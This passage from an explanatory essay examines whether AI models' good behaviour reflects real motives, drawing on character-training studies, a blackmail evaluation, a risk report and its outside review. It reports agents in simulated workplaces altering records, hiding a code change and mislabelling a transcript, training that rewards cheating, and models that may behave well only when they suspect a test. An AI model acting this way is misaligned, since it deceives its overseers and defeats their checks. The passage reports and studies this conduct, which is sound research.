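Good conduct can spread too. Besides admirable stories and reasoned examples, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This was their most efficient material. About 3 million tokens of it improved the model's conduct as much as about 85 million tokens in which the AI itself faced temptations like the one in the blackmail test.

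It also carried over better to unfamiliar situations, while training on scenarios resembling the test mostly improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation that includes the blackmail test. This is real progress, because most of these models were not trained on similar scenarios. But when Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces, it found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

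These results don't contradict MacDiarmid's. In the experiment where good character survived reinforcement learning, the later training was aimed at making the model harmless, while MacDiarmid's team studied training that rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages it. The effect on a model's conduct seems to depend less on how much reinforcement learning it gets than on what that training rewards, which is a problem for developers who can't find every loophole in their tasks.

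The good character may also be incomplete. After the training on documents, a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5. The gap could come from how the questions were worded, but someone who had fully adopted a set of values would presumably give the same answer to both.

### Limited ability and suspected tests

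A model might behave well because it has good motives, because it can't get away with anything worse, or because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 concluded that the risk of its models' misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of the three threats the report covers.

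METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, we can infer little about the models' motives from the low risk, and the models' limited capabilities will offer less reassurance as they improve.

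More capable models are also better at noticing tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, and a model with good motives would behave well either way. But a model that was careful only when it thought someone was watching would also behave well in a test it noticed.

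### From conduct to motives

We can't observe a friend's motives any more than a model's, so we infer them from what the friend does when kindness requires sacrifice, when nobody will find out, and when circumstances change. Researchers can test models in similar ways, and the results so far are mixed. Preferences that look stable in a questionnaire don't make a model work harder. Claude Sonnet 4's good conduct depended partly on being called Claude, whereas a person's doesn't usually depend on their name.

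Judging by the measurements, models don't steadily lose everything human as they become more capable. Pretrained models have become better at predicting people, and character training has made newer models behave better. But what models learned from human text doesn't all stay the same either, because post-training changes how they reason, and rewarding them for cheating can change how they treat everyone.

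They can't show whether a well-behaved model would still behave well if it faced no penalty for misbehaving. The New York diplomats' unpaid parking fines were informative because, until 2002, the diplomats knew nobody could make them pay. It is much harder to convince a capable model that nobody is checking.
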